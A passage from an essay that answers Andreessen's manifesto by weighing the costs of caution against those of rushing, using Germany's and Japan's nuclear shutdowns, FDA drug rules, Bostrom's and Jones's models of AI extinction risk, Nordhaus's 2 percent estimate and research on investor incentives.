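| 1,100 deaths from air pollution, at $7.9 million each | 8.7 |
| 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $50 a tonne | 1.8 |
| More expensive electricity | 1.6 |
| Total cost | about 12 |
| Benefit from fewer accidents and less waste | under 0.2 |

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the journal version of their paper. Even €3 billion is far more than the estimated benefit. Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion in 2016. To justify a cost of €3 billion a year, the closures would have had to prevent an accident of that size about once every 60 years across the ten German reactors, or once in 600 years of running a single reactor. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 combined years of operation, or one per 10,000 years.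 Two accidents are not much evidence, and one in crowded Germany might cost more, but the observed rate is far below the rate needed to justify the closures.

The main dispute is about what replaced the reactors. *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019), published on Energy Transition, a website run by a foundation close to the German Greens, argues that wind and solar power filled the gap while emissions fell. In Jarvis and colleagues' own figures, coal-fired stations produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled.

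Both accounts can be true. Suppose a country gets 25 units of electricity from reactors and 45 from coal, then builds enough wind farms to supply another 25. If it closes the reactors, the wind farms replace them and coal stays at 45. If it keeps the reactors, coal can fall to 20. Energy Transition compares the country with its own past, while Jarvis and colleagues compare it with what could have happened if it had kept the reactors.

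The comparison in *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) would exaggerate the cost of closing Germany's reactors if the closures led the country to build wind farms faster. Deschenes allows for this and says that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

Other estimates of the deaths vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint that also uses hourly data, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates 24,000 by March 2026. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power. An earlier edition of its report assumed that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output, but Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced much of it.

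Germany's decision is good evidence against a rule based only on the danger of going ahead, but weaker evidence against thinking about consequences, because the government did too little of that. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, nobody carried out a cost-benefit study to support the decision. Jarvis told Grist in *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* that the debate had been mostly about electricity prices and carbon emissions, and that air pollution was "a second order consideration at best". Scientists already knew that coal smoke kills people. If the government had taken a few more months to estimate those deaths, it might have closed its coal-fired stations first.

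### Japan after Fukushima

Japan stopped all of its reactors after the accident and burned more fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by 40 percent in some regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power, according to Unintended Consequences' *Should We Reevaluate the Precautionary Principle?* Because prices rose less elsewhere, economists could compare regions to see how the increases affected people.

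Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people then used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects them. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities. An earlier estimate had attributed 1,232 deaths to evacuating the area around the Fukushima plant, so they concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

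That comparison is fragile because the two figures differ by only 48, and officials later attributed more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster. But the 21 cities contain less than a third of Japan's population, so the national toll from cold was probably higher. When Neidell and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2021, they kept the finding about cold weather but left the comparison out of their summary. The evacuation was also a precaution, so some of the deaths in it resulted from caution too. Many of those who died were frail people whom rescuers had hurried out of hospitals and nursing homes.

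In a summary for the Cato Institute, Neidell and colleagues define the Precautionary Principle as the rule that people should not proceed with an activity whose dangers they do not fully understand. Their evidence counts against this strong version of the principle. A weak version would have let Japan weigh the danger of restarting each reactor against the danger of a cold winter.

Too little caution also helped to cause these losses. In 2008, engineers at the company that owned Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. The tsunami that struck three years later was about as high as the engineers had calculated. If the managers had acted on the warning, Japan and Germany might have kept their reactors running.

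### Other reasons for nuclear power's decline

Andreessen says President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants in 1973, and he regrets that the United States never built them. Fear was only one of the reasons. After the oil crisis that year, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made plants that took a decade to build very expensive. Utilities were already cancelling orders several years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

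Recent nuclear projects have had trouble even after getting permission to build. American regulators approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, when the owners expected them to cost about $14 billion. The second began operating in 2024, seven years late, and the pair cost more than $30 billion.

These causes are hard to separate because safety rules also raise construction costs. A builder may have to tear out finished pipes because of a new rule or a mistake in the drawings. Researchers could learn more by comparing reactors of the same design in countries with different rules. South Korea built similar reactors repeatedly and kept its costs under control, which suggests that practice matters as well as regulation.

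The economist John Quiggin (2023) replied to the manifesto that solar power is a much better example of progress than nuclear power. Solar costs have collapsed, and companies were adding about 400 gigawatts a year, almost the capacity of all the world's nuclear plants. Comparing capacity overstates solar's output, because panels produce nothing at night. A year's new panels would generate roughly as much electricity as 70 gigawatts of nuclear plants, still far more than the nuclear capacity added each year. But solar panels were too expensive to replace coal in the 1970s and 1980s, so their later success doesn't reduce what people lost then.

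### Drug approval and thalidomide

Drug regulators face the same choice many times a year, so there is more evidence about the harm caused by making people wait. A 1938 law required American companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies in other countries, Congress also required companies to show that new drugs worked.

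In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the new rule. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the rule and only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the rule, and blamed it for the whole difference. He found little sign that the rule had kept useless drugs off the market. He estimated that its net harm to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

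Critics questioned both halves of the calculation. Peltzman judged how well drugs worked partly from how they sold, but people can go on buying a drug that does nothing. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962 and found that roughly 30 percent were ineffective. The number of new drugs might also have fallen without the new rule. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that during the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain, where the rules were milder. Regulation may explain the difference between the two countries, but probably not the whole American decline.

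Thalidomide is poor evidence for the 1962 rule. The drug was an effective sedative, so its maker could have shown that it worked. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had already kept it off the American market under the 1938 law by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. She was worried about nerve damage at first and did not know that the drug harmed unborn children. The delay still protected people from that harm because it lasted more than a year, and by then doctors in Germany and Australia had noticed the deformities.

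The heart drug practolol is evidence both for and against caution. In the 1970s, when it was on sale in Britain, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and intestines, and its maker withdrew it from general use. But other drugs of the same type turned out to be safer, and some Americans died because those drugs were delayed.

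In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened the wait for new drugs. In a 2008 study, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. This is strong support for reducing delay, but the FDA reduced it by hiring more people to examine the evidence, and companies still had to run the same trials.

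### "A form of murder"

Andreessen applies this charge to anything that slows AI, and his examples of preventable deaths include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* describes his target as regulation, but some rules could speed AI up, such as one requiring hospitals to share their records with researchers. Many policies also slow AI without aiming to. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. If the charge covers every policy that slows AI, it would count a politician's vote to tax data centres to pay for schools as murder.

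Andreessen presumably means that a politician's vote for a safety test is as wrong as murder, since murder in law usually requires an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, which the politician does not have. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to save people can be as bad as killing them. In 1975, James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Rachels thought the two men equally bad. But both men wanted the child dead, so the example does not show that people who fail to save strangers are as bad as killers.

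Andreessen has a better argument, because a ban prevents other people from helping. Snatching away a rope that a stranger has thrown to a drowning swimmer is much closer to killing her than watching from the beach is. A government that bans a medicine it knows to be safe and effective does the same to the patients who need it.

The argument is much weaker when the rescue could hurt somebody else. If the stranger wants to reach the swimmer by driving an untested truck across a crowded beach, a lifeguard may make him check the brakes first. If the swimmer drowns during the check, her death is a real harm of the delay, but the lifeguard has not murdered her.

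People who die because of delay are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send thousands of dollars to save a sick girl whose name they know, but will barely notice if a lack of tax money lets hospitals decline and a few more patients die. Deaths from German coal smoke are similarly anonymous, since no doctor can say which patients would have lived if the reactors had stayed open. These people matter as much as anyone else. But nobody could name most of the victims of leaded petrol either, so the existence of unnamed victims is a reason to count everyone carefully rather than to hurry.

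Anyone who counts the deaths caused by delaying a technology must also count those caused by rushing it. Suppose releasing a medical AI a year early would save 10,000 people, but there is a 2 percent chance that a hidden fault in it would kill a million. On average, the early release would save 10,000 people and kill 20,000, so by Andreessen's reasoning, whoever rushed it would be guilty of murder.

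### AI's medical benefits so far

To estimate how many people a slower pace would kill, researchers need to know how many lives AI saves, and the evidence is promising but does not yet measure that. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Science* in which an AI system and general doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases, the AI made the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time and the doctors 36 percent, though they could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

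Those are large differences, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A correct diagnosis saves a life only if the doctor would otherwise have missed it, the patient gets treatment in time, and the treatment works. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the system to randomly chosen hospitals and comparing deaths there with deaths at the others.

AI has also helped to find new drugs. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had given rentosertib, a drug it had found with AI, to the first patient in a large, late-stage trial. The drug is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills people within a few years. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. The new trial's lead investigator expects approval to take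 three or four years if all goes well. That time goes to testing the drug on people, so faster AI would do little to shorten it.

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

Some philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how much risk the benefits of new technology justify. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an argument for hurrying, which is that the stars are burning energy that could support enormous numbers of people if humanity spread through space. He estimated that every second of delay loses about 100 trillion potential human lives.

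Bostrom then argued that someone who wants as much happiness as possible should still care much more about safety than speed. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of that future. Extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding the delay. On this view, waiting a century is well worth it if it makes a technology even slightly safer.

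The conclusion depends on giving people who may never be born the same weight as people alive today. Someone who cares only about those already alive can't wait 10 million years, or even a hundred, because all those people would be dead by then. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that speed matters more on that view.

### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for wealth. He assumed that AI would make the economy grow by 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it would carry some chance of killing everyone. He measured how good a year of life is with this formula:

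u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, with today's average set to 1. Being dead has a value of 0, and the constant ū raises the value of being alive above that. The number γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the last part of the formula becomes the logarithm of c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness. When γ is 2 or more, happiness approaches a ceiling, however much people consume.

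Jones calculated that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore about as bad for them as losing 6 percent of their consumption. In his model, another year of AI carries that risk but raises consumption by 10 percent, so they should use it. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

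If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer but have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, they should never start, because the risk costs them 12 percent of consumption for a gain of 10 percent. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

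In a second version, people face the whole risk when they first adopt AI. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting, in percent.

| | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 percent growth, and AI halves the death rate | 57 | 29 | 26.5 |
| Infinite wealth | 93 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
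| Infinite wealth, and AI halves the death rate | 95 | 30 | 27 |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would add little, because it could only raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 7. Longer life would add much more. If AI halves the death rate, people live twice as long, and each extra year is worth as much as the years they are risking. This gives some support to Andreessen, who bases his "murder" claim on the lives AI could save rather than the money it could make.

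Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, Jones found that giving more weight to later years lowers it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen life. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from about 30 to 91 percent, because many more people then enjoy the longer lives.

Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would disagree, since humanity can recover from losing 10 percent of people but not from extinction, and they should accept less risk than he calculates to be acceptable. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) added this to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. After correcting an error in his code, he found that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

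### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so carrying on without superintelligence is not safe either.

He supposes that people today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would cure ageing and let them live another 1,400. If superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, building it immediately gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, x must be below 33 percent for the average to exceed 40.

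An average doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. A plan that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the others 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 56, and hardly anyone would call it acceptable. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry, because they may not live to see a later launch, while a healthy child can wait. He also stresses that the model isn't enough to decide what governments should do.

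Häggström, a mathematician who studies the risks of AI, reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper to support going faster and forget its assumptions. The reply was that caring only about existing people could be one part of a fuller moral view.

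The answer also changes if people value the near future more. Suppose the risk of extinction from launching is 50 percent and will never fall. Launching gives people an average of 700 more years of life, compared with 40 if they don't launch, so they should launch at once. But if they count each year as worth 3 percent less than the one before, the 40 years count as about 18, and the 1,400 years they would get from a successful launch count as about 33. Half of 33 is less than 18, so they should never launch. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the answer changes back if life after the launch would be twice as good.

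Bostrom then considers delaying AI while researchers make it safer. In many of his examples, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and pause for a few months or years just before releasing it, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or into secret military projects.

This version of the model can be used to test Andreessen's claim that any slowdown causes deaths. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent, safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, and people value all years equally. The best time to launch is then 9.4 years from now. About 21 percent of the people alive today would die of other causes during the wait, and Andreessen would count them as victims of the delay. But the delay would save lives overall, because the risk of extinction would fall from 50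 percent to 19 percent, and 64 percent of people would live to benefit from the technology instead of 50 percent. If the risk started at 1 percent, or if waiting did not reduce it, the same delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody has yet measured either the starting risk or how quickly research reduces it.

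## Do profit and competition correct harms on their own?

A company deciding whether to wait for a safety test usually compares its own gains and losses, not everyone's. In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that markets do not need people to be "perfect, or even well intentioned", and quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest. Smith's argument holds for the butcher's customers, who soon leave if he sells bad meat, but not for people downstream who fall ill from the waste he tips into the river, since they may never have bought anything from him.

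### Nordhaus's 2 percent

Andreessen's main evidence that self-interest benefits everyone is a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create. Andreessen concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on a free-market blog, describes the estimate as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

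Nordhaus studied who gained when American businesses outside farming learned to make the same goods more cheaply between 1948 and 2001. Companies keep as extra profit whatever part of the saving they don't pass on to buyers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 percent of the saving at first, and that competition then reduces their share by about a fifth each year. If a new process saves $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year and $5.60 in the second. After sixteen years it has kept about $34 of the $1,600 saved, or 2 percent. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

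This is good evidence that buyers get most of the gains from innovation. But the 2 percent is only the makers' share of those gains, and it would be the same however badly a product hurt other people. Suppose leaded petrol was worth $2 to its makers and $98 to drivers, and did $300 of damage to children. The makers would still have been philanthropic by about 50 to 1, while society as a whole lost $200. Nordhaus's data could not show this loss, because a company's costs and prices do not include damage to a child's brain.

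Nordhaus later helped measure some of what his estimate leaves out. In 2011 he, Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn calculated the damage that American industries do by polluting the air. Several industries, including coal-fired power generation and stone quarrying, did more damage than the value they added to the economy.

The 2 percent figure also suggests that markets produce too few good inventions. Suppose a $5 million research project would bring $100 million in benefits. A company that expects to keep only $2 million of that will not fund the project. According to Cafe Hayek, Nordhaus said innovators work for so little partly because they are too optimistic. If so, reflection that led a founder to judge her chances more soberly might benefit her but leave everyone else worse off.

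Andreessen offered a bolder version in March 2026, telling Harry Stebbings in an interview rebroadcast on The a16z Show that users get about 99 percent of the value of any fundamental technology, and that for AI the figure might be 99.9999 percent. His firm, a16z, repeated the higher figure on X without the "might". The higher figure cannot be meant literally. For AI companies to earn $100 billion while keeping one part in a million, AI would have to create $100 quadrillion of value, roughly 800 times what the world produces in a year. If users got 99 percent, AI would have to create $10 trillion, which is at least possible.

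Nordhaus's work cannot settle what share of AI's benefits companies will keep, because his data end in 2001 and his result depends on competitors catching up quickly. If a few companies control the AI that everyone needs, they may keep much more than 2 percent. Even if users get 99 percent of the benefits, AI also affects people who don't use it, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster's AI-generated phone call.

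### A failed bet and a missed Google

Andreessen gave Stebbings figures for his claim that missing a great company costs an investor far more than backing a bad one. A failed start-up loses $10 million, while turning down Google loses $100 billion. If p is the chance that a start-up will be the next Google, the bet breaks even when:

p × $100 billion = $10 million

p is therefore 1 in 10,000. An investor with these payoffs should back a company even if it has a 99.9 percent chance of failing.

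The $100 billion payoff is generous. Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia each had a stake in Google worth about $2 billion when it listed in 2004. With a $2 billion payoff, the bet would break even if it had a 1 in 200 chance of paying off, which is still a long shot.

Now suppose that each such start-up, whether or not it succeeds, has a 10 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm to outsiders. The average harm is $100 million, ten times the investment. For society, the bet breaks even only when p × $100 billion = $110 million, or p = 11 in 10,000. If the real chance is between 1 and 11 in 10,000, an investor who makes no mistake and wishes nobody ill can expect a profit while society as a whole can expect a loss.

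Benefits to other people have the opposite effect. If the investor's $100 billion were only 2 percent of the value the company created, the total value would be $5 trillion, and society's break-even chance would fall to about 2 in 100,000. Investors would then be too cautious, even after accounting for the harm.

| Gains and losses counted | Gain from a success | Average cost of a bet | Break-even chance |
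|---|---|---|---|
| The investor's own | $100 billion | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Also harm to outsiders | $100 billion | $110 million | 11 in 10,000 |
| Also users' gains, if equal to the investor's | $200 billion | $110 million | 5.5 in 10,000 |
| Also users' gains, if the investor keeps 2 percent | $5 trillion | $110 million | 0.22 in 10,000 |

The bottom row is the best case for the manifesto, but Nordhaus's 2 percent is an average for the whole economy, and the share varies by company. A new antibiotic may be worth far more to patients than its maker earns from it. A company that mostly takes customers from a similar rival creates much less value, because most of its investors' gains come at the expense of the rival's investors.

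A large benefit also does not excuse a harm that the company could have avoided cheaply. If a $1 million test would prevent an average of $100 million in harm, the company ought to run the test, whichever row describes it. But as with the earlier safety study, it might not run the test if it counts only its own losses.

### Pressure on start-ups

A *short-term incentive* is a reward, such as a funding round or a quarterly result, that arrives before anyone knows the long-term effects of a decision. Venture investors face such incentives even though their funds last about ten years, because they usually start raising the next fund after three or four years, when few of their companies have had time to succeed. The economist Paul Gompers found in 1996 that young venture firms took their companies public earlier than established firms did, apparently to show results before raising more money.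 He called this "grandstanding".

Until a company goes public or is sold, a fund values it mainly by the price that new investors last paid. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev studied 135 American start-ups with reported values above $1 billion and found that those values were on average 48 percent above a fair estimate. The reported values were calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest ones, which often carried special protections.

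A high valuation also creates pressure to reach a higher one in the next funding round, as Andreessen told Stebbings. Hardly any new investor will pay less than the last one did, because the founders, staff and earlier investors would all hate him for it. Andreessen thinks too much money can be as dangerous to a company as too little, though he says he has never convinced a founder of this. A founder who has to justify a high price within eighteen months has a strong reason to put off a safety study that takes two years.

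Investors may press a company for growth rather than profit. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how companies choose between faster growth and higher profit margins as investors shift their emphasis from one to the other. Investors in start-ups often want growth, so they may accept years of losses but not a safety check that slows sign-ups.

Shareholders have *limited liability*, so a fund can lose no more than it invested in a company, however much harm the company does. This protection makes people willing to invest in companies they do not run, but it also gives them less reason to insist on care. Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that gave American parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. They found that the decision caused the subsidiaries' toxic emissions to rise by 5 to 9 percent.

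Some markets are races in which one company ends up with nearly all the customers, as when people want the messaging app their friends already use. In the earlier example of a new product, a delay for a safety study cost the company 20. If a rival could take the whole market during the delay, the company would lose everything it had hoped to earn, and even a perfect study would not be worth that to the company's owners. Customers would lose much less, since they could use the rival's product.

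Still, venture investors are among the few who will fund work that takes a decade. Moderna started in 2010 with venture money and had no product on the market until its Covid vaccine in December 2020. Andreessen told Stebbings that his firm invests in companies at later stages partly to protect founders from shareholders who have a different attitude to risk and may press them to sell the company or replace the chief executive.

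Shai Bernstein's research gives some support to the idea that private ownership encourages patience. He compared companies that listed on the stock market with companies that planned to list but withdrew, often because share prices had fallen. Other inventors cited the listed companies' later patents about 40 percent less often than those of the companies that withdrew.

In a 2020 review of research on venture capital, Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda found that this patience extends to only a narrow range of technologies. Venture investors prefer ideas they can test cheaply and quickly, such as software, and put much less money into fields such as clean energy. Lerner and Nanda also worried that a few investors control much of the money, and that they now supervise founders less strictly.

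An investor can wait patiently for profits without thinking about harm. But Andreessen gives a good reason to think about it early. He compares a start-up to a cake, where sugar left out of the mix can't be added after baking. He says founders settle a company's product and culture in the first two years and live with their mistakes for as long as the company lasts. If he is right, founders should think hardest about long-term effects during those years, which is also when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to change.

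### Short-termism in listed companies

Successful start-ups often go public, and critics say that stock market investors care too much about the next quarter's profits. Many economists doubt this. One reason, described in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, is that traders do not have to wait for an investment to pay off. If a company announces a good ten-year plan, its share price should rise at once, so even someone who sells next week gains.

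Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers might neglect the long term even if investors were never fooled. Investors use today's profit to forecast later profits, but they cannot see everything a company spends on its future. A manager can cut back on customer service, for example, and report a higher profit this year but lose customers later. Investors know that managers do this, so they assume that every company's profit is somewhat inflated. If one manager refused to inflate profit, investors would still discount it, and his company would look worse than it was. Managers therefore all cut back, although they would be better off if none did.

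In Stein's model, a manager accepts an investment only if its yearly return is at least:

[(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πa / r] − 1

Here r is the return that shareholders require, and π is the fraction of his shares that the manager expects to sell soon. The number a is how much investors raise their forecast of yearly profit for each extra dollar of profit today. If r is 10 percent, a manager who expects to sell no shares will accept any investment that returns at least 10 percent. If he expects to sell a tenth of his shares and a is 0.1, he will require a return of 34 percent. If a is 0.5, he will require 83 percent, and the company will turn down many good projects.

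The model may also explain why start-ups face less of this pressure. Investors can learn little about a young company's future from its current profits, so a is small. Stein repeats a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups that they do not worry about current earnings "until they turn positive".

Surveys suggest that managers often behave as Stein predicted. In 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of about 400 financial executives. Eighty percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target, and 55 percent would delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More Short-Term Oriented?* cites an earlier survey in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified. These answers are not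 proof, because executives may be blaming investors for their own decisions.

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared American companies that just met Wall Street's profit forecasts with companies that just missed them. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met the forecasts, which suggests that some of them had cut research to meet them. Top executives at the companies that just met the forecasts also earned 3.6 percent more and were less likely to leave in the following year. Terry warns that these comparisons do not prove cause and effect.

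Terry then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that short-term pressure slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and leaves people about 1 percent worse off. But it makes the companies themselves about 1 percent more valuable, because it stops managers from spending money on research that mainly adds to their own prestige. Society loses because other companies would have learned from some of that research. If he is right, shareholders benefit from the pressure and have no reason to end it.

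Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago doubts that short-termism is a serious problem. In a 2017 paper, he noted that critics had been complaining about it for more than 35 years. If they were right, American companies should have run short of profitable products by then, but profits were high by historical standards. Venture funds should also have earned exceptional returns by financing the long-term projects that listed companies neglected, but he found little long-term evidence that they had.

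Kaplan's evidence counts against the claim that short-termism is ruining American business. It is weaker evidence against Terry's estimate that short-termism lowers growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, because a loss that small would be hard to spot in profit figures. High profits also don't show that companies treat outsiders well, since a factory can raise its profits by dumping its waste instead of cleaning it up.

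The legal scholar Mark Roe, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), argues that people often blame short-term thinking for harms with other causes. Companies pollute because the harm falls on others. If a company planned to leak toxins into the groundwater every year for decades, its long horizon would make the plan worse. Leaded petrol supports his argument, since its makers defended it for half a century. Roe therefore expects policies such as lower taxes on shares held for longer to do little about climate change.

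An owner's time horizon does matter when the company will eventually have to pay for the harm. Suppose the victims of a product will fall ill and sue in twelve years. A family that expects to still own the company at that point has a selfish reason to be careful. A venture fund that will sell its shares in eight years has much less reason, unless the buyer notices the danger and pays less for the shares.

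### Making companies pay for harm to outsiders

If companies do harm because other people suffer the consequences, the obvious remedy is to make the companies bear them. In *What Happened to Silicon Valley?* (2026), the publisher Tim O'Reilly similarly argues that the value of technology in general depends on the rules and incentives around it. He wants customers to be able to take their data to a rival, and he wants different companies' products to work together. Dissatisfied users could then leave more easily, which would strengthen the market discipline that Andreessen praises but would not help people harmed by a product they had never used.

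Liability lets victims claim damages from the company, which gives the people who know most about a product a reason to use that knowledge to prevent harm. But it would hardly affect the investor in Andreessen's example. Nearly all the start-ups fail, and a failed company has no money left for its victims. Only a successful one could pay the $1 billion. That would reduce the average gain per success from $100 billion to $99.9 billion, and the investor's break-even chance would still be almost exactly 1 in 10,000.

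Compulsory insurance would make a much bigger difference. An insurer that knew the odds would charge each start-up about $100 million in advance. The investor would then have to put in $110 million, and the bet would break even at 11 in 10,000, as it does when the harm to outsiders counts in full.

Insurers can also reward careful customers with lower prices. Until the mid-1990s, a public fund in Michigan paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, whether or not the owners had looked after them. When the state ended the scheme, owners had to buy private insurance, which was more expensive for risky tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. But insurers knew a great deal about fuel tanks, and they have no record of past losses for a new technology, so they may refuse to cover it or guess at the price.

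Disclosure laws make companies publish information about the harm they may be doing. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most after the early reports later cut their emissions more than similar companies did. The main weakness of disclosure is that a company can avoid reporting a harm by not measuring it. A law can require particular tests, but then officials have to know which tests to ask for.

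Regulation can take effect before anyone gets hurt, and it works even if a company could not afford to compensate its victims. A government can tax each tonne of pollution and leave companies to find the cheapest way to reduce it, or it can keep a product off the market until it passes a test. The main weakness, which Hayek described, is that officials know less than the people they regulate. They may be too strict, as American regulators were with some heart drugs, or rely too much on the industry's own evidence, as the Public Health Service did with lead.

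None of these remedies helps when investors are too cautious, as in the bottom row of the table. Governments deal with that problem through patents, research grants and prizes. The manifesto is compatible with some of this, because Andreessen lists basic research among the things that wealth from markets should pay for.

### Evidence that markets are enough

Share prices provide one test of whether markets punish companies for harming outsiders. A company's shares usually fall when news of its wrongdoing comes out. If they fall by more than the fines and damages it is likely to pay, investors probably expect it to lose business too. Jonathan Karpoff and his colleagues used this method on companies that had falsified their accounts, and found that damage to reputation cost them about 7.5 times as much as the legal penalties. In a separate study of companies that had broken environmental laws,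 share values fell by about as much as the legal penalties, so the companies seemed to lose little or no business.

The difference fits the butcher example. False accounts hurt investors and lenders, who can take their money elsewhere, but most victims of pollution have no money or business to withdraw from the polluter. To show that markets are enough, a defender of the manifesto would need to find many companies that hurt only outsiders, faced no legal penalty, and still lost enough business to make them stop.

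Profit and competition do sometimes correct a harm. In April 1990, after a boycott, StarKist announced that it would stop buying tuna from boats that killed dolphins in their nets, and its two main American rivals quickly did the same. Shoppers had seen film of the dying dolphins and cared about them, and they could easily buy other food. Customers are much less likely to act when they can't see a harm, or when avoiding it is expensive or difficult.

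A broader test would compare how quickly companies gave up the same harmful product in countries with and without rules against it. A fair test would have to include products that companies dropped before any government acted, because histories of disasters leave those out.

Leaded petrol would count heavily against the manifesto in such a comparison. Oil companies sold unleaded petrol where governments required it but kept selling leaded petrol in many countries that had no such requirement. Long after most rich countries had stopped using leaded petrol, Innospec, a maker of the lead additive, bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. It pleaded guilty in 2010. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, almost 99 years after William Mansfield Clark's warning.

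## What happened at Facebook and Character.AI

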